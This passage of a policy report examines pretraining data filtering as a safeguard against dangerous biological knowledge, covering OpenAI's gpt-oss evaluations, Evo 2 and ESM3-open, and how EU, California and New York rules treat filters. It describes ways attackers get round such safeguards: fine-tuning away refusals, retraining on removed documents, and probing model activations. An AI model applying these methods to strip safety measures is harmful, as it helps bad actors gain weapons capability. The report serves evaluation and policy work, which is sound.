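| Meta | How far the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Silent in the definition |
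| Microsoft | Whether the model has a tracked capability, and at what level | Silent in the definition |
| Amazon | Whether the model has crossed a critical capability threshold | Silent in the definition |
| xAI | Results against numerical thresholds | Silent in the definition |
| NVIDIA | Capabilities, intended use and autonomy | No capability threshold to compare |
| Frontier Model Forum, guidance | Capability first, then mitigations | Named as a mitigation |
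| METR, example framework | Versions with the fewest mitigations | Named as a mitigation and as a way to stay below a tier |
| METR, template for less advanced developers | Benchmark scores and training data | Silent, but special biological or chemical training triggers stricter measures |

Anthropic has changed its approach since the version in the table. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy tied each capability level to required mitigations and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has chapters on a safety roadmap and on Risk Reports, with rules for external review. If a report assesses the overall risk, it matters less whether the filter counts as part of the model's capability or as a mitigation, as long as Anthropic counts it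 only once and gives reviewers the evidence that it works.

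## What developers reported for filtered models they released

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight language models pretrained on filtered data. Version 2 of its framework was in force, so OpenAI tested what an attacker could get out of the larger model by removing its refusals, retraining it and letting it search the web. OpenAI judged that even the modified model stayed below the High threshold. It did not report what the same model would have scored without the filter.

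### How OpenAI filtered and attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, from a training set of trillions of tokens. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The model card does not report how much text the filters removed or how much they missed. A separate study of the model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI also cut the amount of text from several biology-related datasets by about half.

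OpenAI first tested the default model with its refusals in place. The model didn't reach the indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. This result means little for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the default model scored zero because it refused to answer.

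Wallace and colleagues therefore attacked the model themselves, using what they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, a strong system for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers began the attack by training gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on a set of graduate-level science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and rewarded it on tasks that included the WMDP questions and exercises on unwritten laboratory know-how. In early experiments, the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers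 also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

This attack is serious, but it is better suited to a model trained to refuse than to one that lacks the knowledge. Reinforcement learning mainly improves how a model uses what it knows or can look up. The direct way to restore missing facts is to continue pretraining on the documents that the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might have raised the scores further, but they didn't try it. OpenAI could have tried it more easily than any attacker, since it could rerun the filter to find the removed documents. The budget it assumed for the attacker would probably have covered the computation.

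### The biology and cybersecurity results

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with human experts, with a refusal-free version of o3, and with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

| Biology test | Human expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
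| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long written answers on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
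| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The model card ranks o3 first on the multiple-choice questions too. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so its figures don't exactly match the card's, and a one-point lead is too small to matter.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran its own tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average across four of SecureBio's automated tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. But OpenAI says in the model card that the retrained model falls short of o3 in overall reliability and depth. That assessment also covers longer design tasks and manual probing by experts, which may explain the difference.

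OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. In biology, the best support for that conclusion is the model's weakness at finding errors in protocols, the skill on which it stayed below the experts despite the extra training. A novice whose experiment has failed needs this kind of help.

The test conditions may have slightly understated what the model could do for an attacker. The researchers blocked certain websites, including a large public collection of laboratory protocols, to stop the model from looking up the answers. But a real user could consult those sites, and a filtered model has more to gain from them than a model that already knows the material.

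OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open-weight models as a group more dangerous, and decided that it would add little to the danger. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the three competing models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look less exceptional without making it less dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach the High level in small steps, each of which looks harmless compared with the last.

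The retraining hardly changed the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 challenges from hacking contests, which require breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges held out of its training. Every model failed to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network unless it had help.

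The original gpt-oss never refused these cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web search didn't help much either. The retrained model didn't try to search in 74% of its runs, and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures were general, such as giving up too early or misusing its tools. OpenAI's filters targeted CBRN material, so there is no reason to think an unfiltered twin would have done much better. For cybersecurity, the twin score, the refusal-free score and the attacker score were probably close, and OpenAI's conclusion holds whichever one a framework requires.

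### Whether the filter lowered the biology scores

OpenAI's o4-mini is the closest thing to a control in the study, because it does about as well as gpt-oss on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to beat gpt-oss in biology. They used the same training to remove both models' refusals, and the two then scored about the same in biology.

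Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins" for safety, and that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. Both conclusions apply to the biology datasets that OpenAI cut by half. A model can still learn most of a subject after half of the ordinary texts on it are removed, because the remaining texts repeat the same facts. Deleting every document that explains a particular dangerous technique could have a much larger effect.

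OpenAI reported no unfiltered control for gpt-oss, and comparing it with o4-mini can't reveal the effect of the CBRN filter because o4-mini was probably filtered too. OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering" of the data for o3 and o4-mini. The earlier system card for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025) lists removing content that could help spread CBRN weapons among the safeguards introduced with the o-series, which includes all three models. If both gpt-oss and o4-mini learned from data without that content, we would expect equal scores whether the filter had a large effect or none. The two models also differ in other ways that could hide a modest loss of capability from the filter.

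At least one safety researcher outside OpenAI doubted at the time that the filter had a visible effect. A good filter for dangerous biology should remove a lot of virology text and greatly lower a model's score on virology questions, but gpt-oss showed no obvious weakness there. Every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong.

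The objection is reasonable, but the scores don't prove it. These questions are about laboratory practice, and a filter aimed at weapons might leave most ordinary virology in place. Web search may also have supplied some of what was missing. And a filtered model can beat the average human and still score well below the same model trained on unfiltered data.

If the filter had no effect, the refusal-free score equals the twin score, and the evidence that gpt-oss is below High in biology is equally good on either reading. If the filter worked well, the twin might have been above High, and gpt-oss would then be over the threshold on the twin reading and under it on the other two. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show which case is true. It supports a claim about the attacker score, but only for the attacker that Wallace and colleagues described, and that score is a lower bound because they left out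 the retraining most likely to reverse a filter. The variant without refusals also provides a refusal-free score. Neither score supports the claim that the filter made gpt-oss safer.

### What outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside expert, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in protocols and created TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols aren't available online. It also separated failures due to refusals from failures due to lack of ability.

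OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- The reviewers wanted it to let the model make several attempts at each task and keep the best one, in all its tests. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
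- They proposed measuring how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused its harmless test questions anyway, so the result wouldn't reveal much about real malicious requests.

In October 2025, METR published its own account of the review. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and it judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. METR counted eight of the 17 as carried out, while OpenAI reported nine. The difference may be the request for clear criteria for rating a model High, the one urgent request that METR counts as only partly met.

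OpenAI has not published those criteria. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. This lack of disclosure weakens the public case for gpt-oss more than any single score does. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The retrained gpt-oss also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but readers can't check how much higher it would have needed to score for OpenAI to rate it High.

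The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR's non-disclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. METR says its conclusions did not change in that process, although it removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

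METR notes that the review left out the case where a biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. This gap is important for a filtered model because the start-up could restore much of the missing biology without intending harm, and an attacker could then download the improved model. Neither METR's urgent requests nor the changes OpenAI lists include retraining gpt-oss on the documents the filter removed.

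### What "pre-mitigation" meant for GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss. In 2024, it had rated GPT-4o low for CBRN risk "before mitigations", even though it counted the filtering as a mitigation. OpenAI does not define "before mitigations" in GPT-4o's system card. It says that most effective safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context, and it presents filtering as an additional layer.

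OpenAI defined "pre-mitigation" for its o-series models. According to the o3-mini card, pre-mitigation models exist only for research and differ from the released models in their post-training. OpenAI trains them to help even when the answer would be unsafe, and leaves out the additional safety training. It used nearly the same definition for its deep research tool a month later. The definition doesn't mention pretraining, where the filtering happens.

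The o3-mini card also includes results for a model labelled "o1 (Pre-Mitigation)". This version of o1 was almost certainly trained on filtered data, because OpenAI says that it introduced CBRN filtering with the o-series and that its pre-mitigation models differ in post-training. This is an inference, since the card does not describe o1's pretraining separately. On this evidence, "pre-mitigation" meant o1's score without refusals, as "before mitigations" did for GPT-4o.

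OpenAI could measure the effect of refusals because it had models with and without them. Ten experts on nuclear and radiological weapons held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation o3-mini and at first rated eight of them as high risk, though reviewers later lowered all eight ratings. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the released version, the model mostly refused, and every answer was rated low risk. There was no similar comparison for the filter.

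Even the comparison of refusals was imperfect. On ProtocolQA, the pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 18% and the released version 23%. Refusing to answer can't raise a score, so the difference must come from something else in post-training or from chance. A "pre-mitigation" model may therefore score lower than the released version, even though it is meant to represent that version at its most dangerous. As a precaution, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave o3-mini the same risk ratings before and after mitigations.

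### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for published models that learn from biological sequences instead of text, according to Maiwald and colleagues. Users give these models a sequence and get back a prediction or another sequence, so the models rarely have refusals to remove, and the filter may be the only safeguard left once the weights are public.

Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion therefore covers viruses that infect people but not those that infect only bacteria.

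*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of how well this exclusion holds up. The paper fine-tunes the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on sequences from the excluded viruses. One test measures whether the model becomes better at predicting viral sequences in general. Another measures how well it predicts the effects of mutations, and a third measures how well it predicts virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes.

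For mutations and virulence, researchers also test the model with probes, which are simple predictors trained on the model's internal activity without changing the model itself. If a probe can predict virulence from the filtered model's activity, the model carries useful information about dangerous viruses even though it never trained on them. It might have learned this from data on other organisms. A tester who looked only at the model's ordinary output could miss this information, and an attacker could train a probe to use it.

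The retraining of Evo 2 described earlier improved some of its abilities, but it can't show how much the filter had taken away.

As an invented example, suppose a filtered model scores 0.1 on a test of viral mutations and 0.3 after retraining. If an otherwise identical unfiltered model would also have scored 0.3, the filter lowered the score by 0.2 and retraining restored all of it. If the unfiltered model would have scored 0.6, retraining restored only 40% of the loss. If it would have scored 0.1, the filter had no effect, and the improvement came from extra training on viruses that would have helped the unfiltered model just as much. Any of these could be true of Evo 2, because there is no unfiltered version to test. Maiwald and colleagues' controls make the last case a realistic possibility, since their unfiltered protein model was nearly as poor at influenza as the filtered one.

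The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, they found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. Comparable results are missing for gpt-oss and Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues cite no retraining test for ESM3-open, so anyone who needed its attacker score would have to measure it. Their experiments on similar models suggest that an attacker with the missing sequences could recover the lost ability for less than $100.

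### A specialised model from 2026

Filtering is now common in general language models too. Maiwald and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemma as examples. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier reports on both families for estimating the danger from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. A refusal rate does not show whether a filter worked, because a model can refuse equally often whether or not it knows the answer.

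OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) covers a model for life-science research that OpenAI tested on useful work in medicinal chemistry and genomics. OpenAI did not specifically train this model on virology or the creation of biological threats. The model scored below GPT-5.5 Pro, one of OpenAI's general models, on the company's tests of dangerous biology, as OpenAI had expected.

Leaving a subject out of specialised training is a weaker safeguard than filtering it out of pretraining. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's general training data may still have included a great deal of virology. If so, the model mainly lacks practice with the subject, and a modest amount of fine-tuning might close the gap. GPT-5.5 Pro isn't a reliable unfiltered comparison, because the two models may differ in much more than their virology training. The lower score is good evidence about GPT-Rosalind-5.5's capability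 as OpenAI tested it. To show that the choice of training data caused the lower score, OpenAI would need to give the same model the missing virology training and measure how much its score rose.

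## How laws and official codes treat built-in safeguards

OpenAI chose how much to publish about the filters on GPT-4o and gpt-oss. Developers of the largest models now have legal duties to assess and report danger in the European Union and California, and will have them in New York from January 2027. Under all three laws, whether a model is covered depends mainly on the amount of computation used to train it. Filtering the training data hardly changes that amount, so a developer can't avoid the laws that way. The EU's code of practice comes close to requiring developers to measure the attacker score, with separate evidence for any filter they rely on. California lets each developer choose its own measure, then requires the developer to use it.

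### Whether filtering can keep a model out of the EU's systemic-risk class

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market, if their models are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative.

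Training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. If a filter removes 1% of the examples and the developer doesn't replace them, computation falls by about 1%. A planned run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would shrink to 1.98 × 10²⁶, which is still almost twenty times the limit.

Even so, a provider over the limit can ask to stay out of the class. Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, allows it to argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". A lack of knowledge about dangerous viruses could be such a characteristic. Neither article mentions data filtering, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which arguments the Commission will consider.

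A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and should support the claim with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, including "data curation and processing techniques". A data filter is therefore relevant evidence, but it is unlikely to be enough. The model is compared with the most advanced models in general, so removing weapons-related biology while leaving mathematics, programming and most of science intact would hardly change its standing. The provider also bears the burden of proof.

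Alternatively, a provider can accept that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't allow this argument to rely on mitigations, whether applied or planned, though the provider may count them later towards its duty to reduce the risk. The guidelines don't specify whether a data filter is a mitigation. Since the EU's code of practice lists filtering as one, the Commission would probably reject an argument that relied on it, though this is an inference.

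The provider might reply that the knowledge is now missing from the weights themselves. This reply has some force, because in the earlier thought experiment the Commission's rule would exclude the argument of the developer that removed documents for safety but not that of the developer that removed them as bad scans, even though their weights are identical. In practice, both arguments would probably fail anyway, because the code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A biology filter affects only part of the CBRN risk.

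The timing also makes the argument difficult. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit, and the Commission expects them to estimate the computation before pretraining starts. A provider may therefore have to argue from forecasts. Forecasts based on small filtered models would provide little evidence about a large one, because the effect of filtering changes with model size. Submitting an argument doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they might if the provider retrained the model on the removed documents.

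The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

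### Which version the EU's code requires developers to test

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models classed as posing systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission expects providers that haven't signed to report how they will comply by other means.

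Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data almost certainly counts as a safety mitigation under the chapter, whose first example of one is "filtering and cleaning training data". The illustration that follows mentions data that could teach a model bad habits, such as giving a false account of its own reasoning, and not dangerous knowledge, but it is only an illustration. Elsewhere, the chapter encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities, which is the aim of a narrow biology filter.

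Under the code, evaluation teams should have adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". This doesn't require a developer to pretrain an unfiltered twin. Given the classification above, a rule that required testing the model before all mitigations would make the twin's score the relevant one.

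The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, and the code suggests fine-tuning, tools and better prompts. They must elicit capabilities at least as well as the attackers in their risk scenarios could, and give the model at least the tools it is likely to have in normal use. A test that meets these requirements amounts to measuring the attacker score. The code doesn't mention retraining a filtered model on the documents its developer removed, but a signatory whose scenario includes an attacker with similar documents would need to try something like it.

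The code is less clear about what a signatory must do with an unfiltered twin it has already trained. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run and counts everything the provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model, so a twin from a separate run would be a different model. But under the code's glossary, one model can have versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations", and the risk assessment includes versions with few or no mitigations. An unfiltered twin also fits that description. Signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the twin's results.

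The position is clearer for unlearning and gradient routing. A copy saved before unlearning and a gradient-routed model with its reserved parameters still in place both come from the same pretraining run as the final model. They are versions of the released model with fewer mitigations, so the signatory should include them in its assessment. The code therefore leads to different tests for developers who remove the same knowledge by different methods. A developer who unlearns it has to consider the version that still has it, while one who filters the data usually has no such version.

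### What a signatory must report about its filter

Signatories to the Code of Practice set their own risk tiers, mainly in terms of capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. A pretraining data filter that reduces capability can therefore keep a model in a lower tier. Under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, a developer whose filter does this may never have to provide evidence that the filter works.

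The code largely closes that gap. Before release, a signatory must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, even if the model has reached no new tier. The decision must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for mitigations that attackers get around. The more the decision depends on a particular mitigation, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it, including against fine-tuning. If a signatory judges the risk from biological weapons acceptable because of a filter, it must test that filter under attack.

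The signatory must describe this work in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers how the developer trained the model, on what data, and how this differs from its other models. It must also describe every safety mitigation, show that each is robust enough, and state its limitations. The developer therefore has to report any filter separately from the capability score. This goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework did for models below its High threshold.

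The report must also compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. This comparison shows what refusals achieve, but not what a filter achieves, because both figures come from a model trained on filtered data. In the earlier invented example, a report could compare the released product's 6% with the 54% that testers reached using web search, and leave out the 62% scored by the matching model trained without the filter. The AI Office would learn that the developer had used a filter and how well it withstood attack, but not how much it had lowered the score.

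Outsiders may learn much less. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. They may well remove a list of the biology papers a filter caught, since it would help anyone trying to restore that knowledge to the model.

The code also applies when a developer connects a filtered model to a search engine a year after release. If new tools would materially change the model's capabilities, the signatory must reassess the risks and update its report before users get the change.

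A filter can still save a signatory some work, because the code relaxes several duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model, including the duty to have outside experts test it. To count as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk, the model must score no higher than an approved reference model on simple benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference between the two that would materially raise the risk. A biology filter makes the first condition easier to meet. If the reference model was filtered and the new model was not, the new model might get the same benchmark score, but it could fail the second condition because its developer would know that a safeguard was missing.

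Signatories also don't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of some open-weight model. The code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse in the dangerous fields. A filtered model might know less virology than a published model and still write much better attack software. Exempting it for its weaker virology would leave a model with that stronger attack capability unprotected, so the sensible reading is that an exempt model must be worse at everything relevant to the risks.

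### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the relevant duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law has no procedure for developers to argue that a filtered model is safe enough to be exempt.

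The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it applies mitigations based on the results. The law doesn't specify whether testers should remove refusals, retrain the model or give it tools, and it doesn't mention training data. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators merged the bill's definition of "dangerous capabilities" into its definition of "catastrophic risk", so the final law lacks a separate definition that could have settled how to test for them.

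California law lets developers choose which score to use, but they must follow that choice once they publish it in their framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests of what an attacker could extract, so a company with that framework would break the law if it tested only with closed-book questions. A company whose framework specified only a refusal-free score would comply by reporting that score.

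The disclosure rules have a similar gap. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It must therefore disclose data filtering that was one of those steps, but could leave out filtering it did as routine practice outside the framework. Developers may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, if they explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

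SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. No provision deals directly with the label a developer puts on a score, but this prohibition could apply to it. If a developer knows that its filtered model scores 38% without web search and 54% with it, publishing only the 38% as the most the model can do would be hard to defend. Calling the 38% a "pre-mitigation" score is less clearly misleading, because OpenAI has used the term in much the same way for years, and the law protects statements made reasonably and in good faith.

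California's definition of catastrophic risk also affects how much the search result matters. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. It excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion probably applies if a filtered model only finds and repeats public pages, but a model that explains those pages to a novice and works out why an experiment failed is giving help that the pages don't contain. The EU's code has no such exclusion, although its description of CBRN risk refers to significantly lowering the barriers for attackers.

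New York's RAISE Act will probably treat filtering much the same way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the act's text with California's and adopted the same definition of a covered model. The original bill had also required training costs above $100 million. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both states require frameworks explaining how developers set their thresholds for catastrophic risk. As in California, large developers are those with revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

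The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 are voluntary and leave even more to the developer. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to consider both a model's capabilities and how well its mitigations work. Under that wording, a developer can count a pretraining data filter either as a mitigation or as part of what determines the model's capabilities.

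### One filtered model under three laws

The invented model from earlier scores 38% without refusals and 54% when testers also give it web search. Its unfiltered twin scores 62%. Suppose the developer trained each with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns more than $500 million a year, has signed the EU's code, and set its threshold for biological weapons at 50%. It sells the filtered model with web search and keeps the twin for internal research.

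| | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the filter affect whether the law applies? | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Which score counts? | The attacker score, 54% | The one the developer's framework specifies | Probably as in California |
| Is the model over the threshold? | Yes | Yes at 54% or 62%, no at 38% | Probably as in California |
| Must the developer disclose the filter? | Yes, to the AI Office | Only if filtering is a step under its framework | Probably as in California |
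| Does the law cover the stored twin? | Unclear | Yes | Probably |

The EU and California can therefore reach opposite results for the same model. If the developer's framework specified the refusal-free score, the developer could tell Californians that the model was below the threshold while reporting to the AI Office that it was above. A company that operates in both places would find this awkward to explain and might use the stricter test everywhere, though California's law doesn't require it to.

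Another reason the two laws treat the twin differently is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. A twin kept only to measure the filter might therefore fall outside the Act, unless the AI Office treated it as a version of the released model. SB 53 has no such exception, and the twin is a frontier model in its own right because it passed the computation limit. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "storage", and the developer's framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. California's law thus focuses more on the risk of the twin being stolen, though it doesn't require anyone to report the twin's score.

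If the developer had trained the filtered model with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would be above the EU's threshold but below the one both states use. It would still score 54% with web search, but neither state's law would require the developer to assess it.

Removing web search from the product changes the EU result only if the relevant attackers can't add it themselves. Customers of a closed model can paste documents into a prompt, but they can't make the model run its own searches unless the service allows it. The attacker score might then fall below 50%, and the developer would have to show that its filter withstands the remaining attacks. If the developer published the weights, anyone could add search, so the 54% score would apply again. The code requires mitigations that suit how a developer releases its model, and this filter alone would not be enough.

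## How to measure and report a filtered model's capability

Under the EU's code, a developer that relies on a filter has to show that it works, but most developers have no unfiltered model to compare with the filtered one. They can still estimate how much capability the filter removed by training pairs of small models with and without the filter, training a copy of the finished model on the removed documents, or using a training method that produces both filtered and unfiltered versions.

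### Training small pairs

To estimate the twin score, a developer can train several small models on the filtered data and matching ones on the full data, measure the gap at each size, and project it to full size. Developers usually increase a model's parameters and its training text together, so a model one-tenth the size takes about a hundredth of the computation. Pairs at one-tenth, one-twentieth and one-fortieth of full size would together take about 2.6% as much computation as the main run.

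The gap between small models is usually too small, because filtering has more effect on larger ones, so the developer has to project the trend. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, extra computation reduced loss on the unwanted subject more slowly for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. If both losses follow simple power laws in the computation C, with A·C^(−α) for the unfiltered models and B·C^(−β) for the filtered ones, the ratio of filtered to unfiltered loss is

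(B/A) × C^(α−β),

which grows with C because α is larger than β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filtered model's loss is 5% higher at one size and 10% higher with ten times the computation. The ratio then grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, with every tenfold increase. After four more such increases, the filtered model's loss would be about a third higher than its twin's (1.10 × 1.048⁴ ≈ 1.33). A developer who assumed that the gap would stay at 10% would badly underestimate the twin.

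The projection can also overestimate the filter's effect. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which a roughly constant number of malicious documents could influence models of any size. They infer that larger models need more accurate filters. If so, the full-size model could learn more from the documents a filter misses than the developer would predict from the small pairs.

The developer also has to convert loss into a test score. In the token-level experiments, models below 1.8 billion parameters did so poorly on medical questions, even without filtering, that the filter's effect couldn't be measured. Evidence from larger models is also limited, because Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters but only one per method at the two largest sizes. A developer using this method should therefore report the twin score as a range.

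### Returning the removed documents

A developer can also take a copy of the finished model that does not refuse requests, continue pretraining it on the documents the filter removed, and test it at intervals. The compute for one pass through those documents is roughly proportional to their share of the training data, so if the filter removed 1% of the text, the pass takes about 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

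This directly measures the attacker score for someone who has the removed documents. A developer without a twin has no unfiltered score to aim for, so it should record the score at each stage and continue until it stops rising. The final score is a rough estimate of the twin score.

An experiment by Roland and colleagues supports this estimate. They trained an 800-million-parameter model without text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp. They then trained copies of the model, each on one of these subjects mixed with general text. The copies predicted text on their subject about as well as models that had learned it during pretraining. But each subject had only about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for the general text, and a larger subject might be harder to add after pretraining.

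Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start. If so, an estimate made by retraining the filtered model would be too low. The estimate can also be too high, as in the protein experiments, where some retrained models beat their unfiltered controls. Some of the gain from retraining may come from practice with the test's style and vocabulary. The developer can check this by training another copy of the filtered model on the same amount of permitted biology.

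The choice of test also matters. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from the documents that accompany WMDP, retrained their models on the same documents, and tested them with WMDP questions. This was a reasonable way to study filtering, but a developer who did the same would learn little about the model's capability in dangerous subjects outside the benchmark, where the filter might catch much less.

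### Producing both versions in one run

Gradient routing confines knowledge of a subject to parameters that the developer can remove. Testing the model before and after removal gives something close to the twin score and the refusal-free score, provided neither version refuses. Roland and colleagues produced five versions from one pretraining run, where ordinary filtering would need five runs, but the layers that hold the removable modules had up to 10% more active parameters. They warn that the method would take significant engineering effort in a commercial system. Nobody yet knows how instruction or refusal training would affect the separation. The developer also has to choose gradient routing before pretraining, so it can't be used to test a filtered model that already exists.

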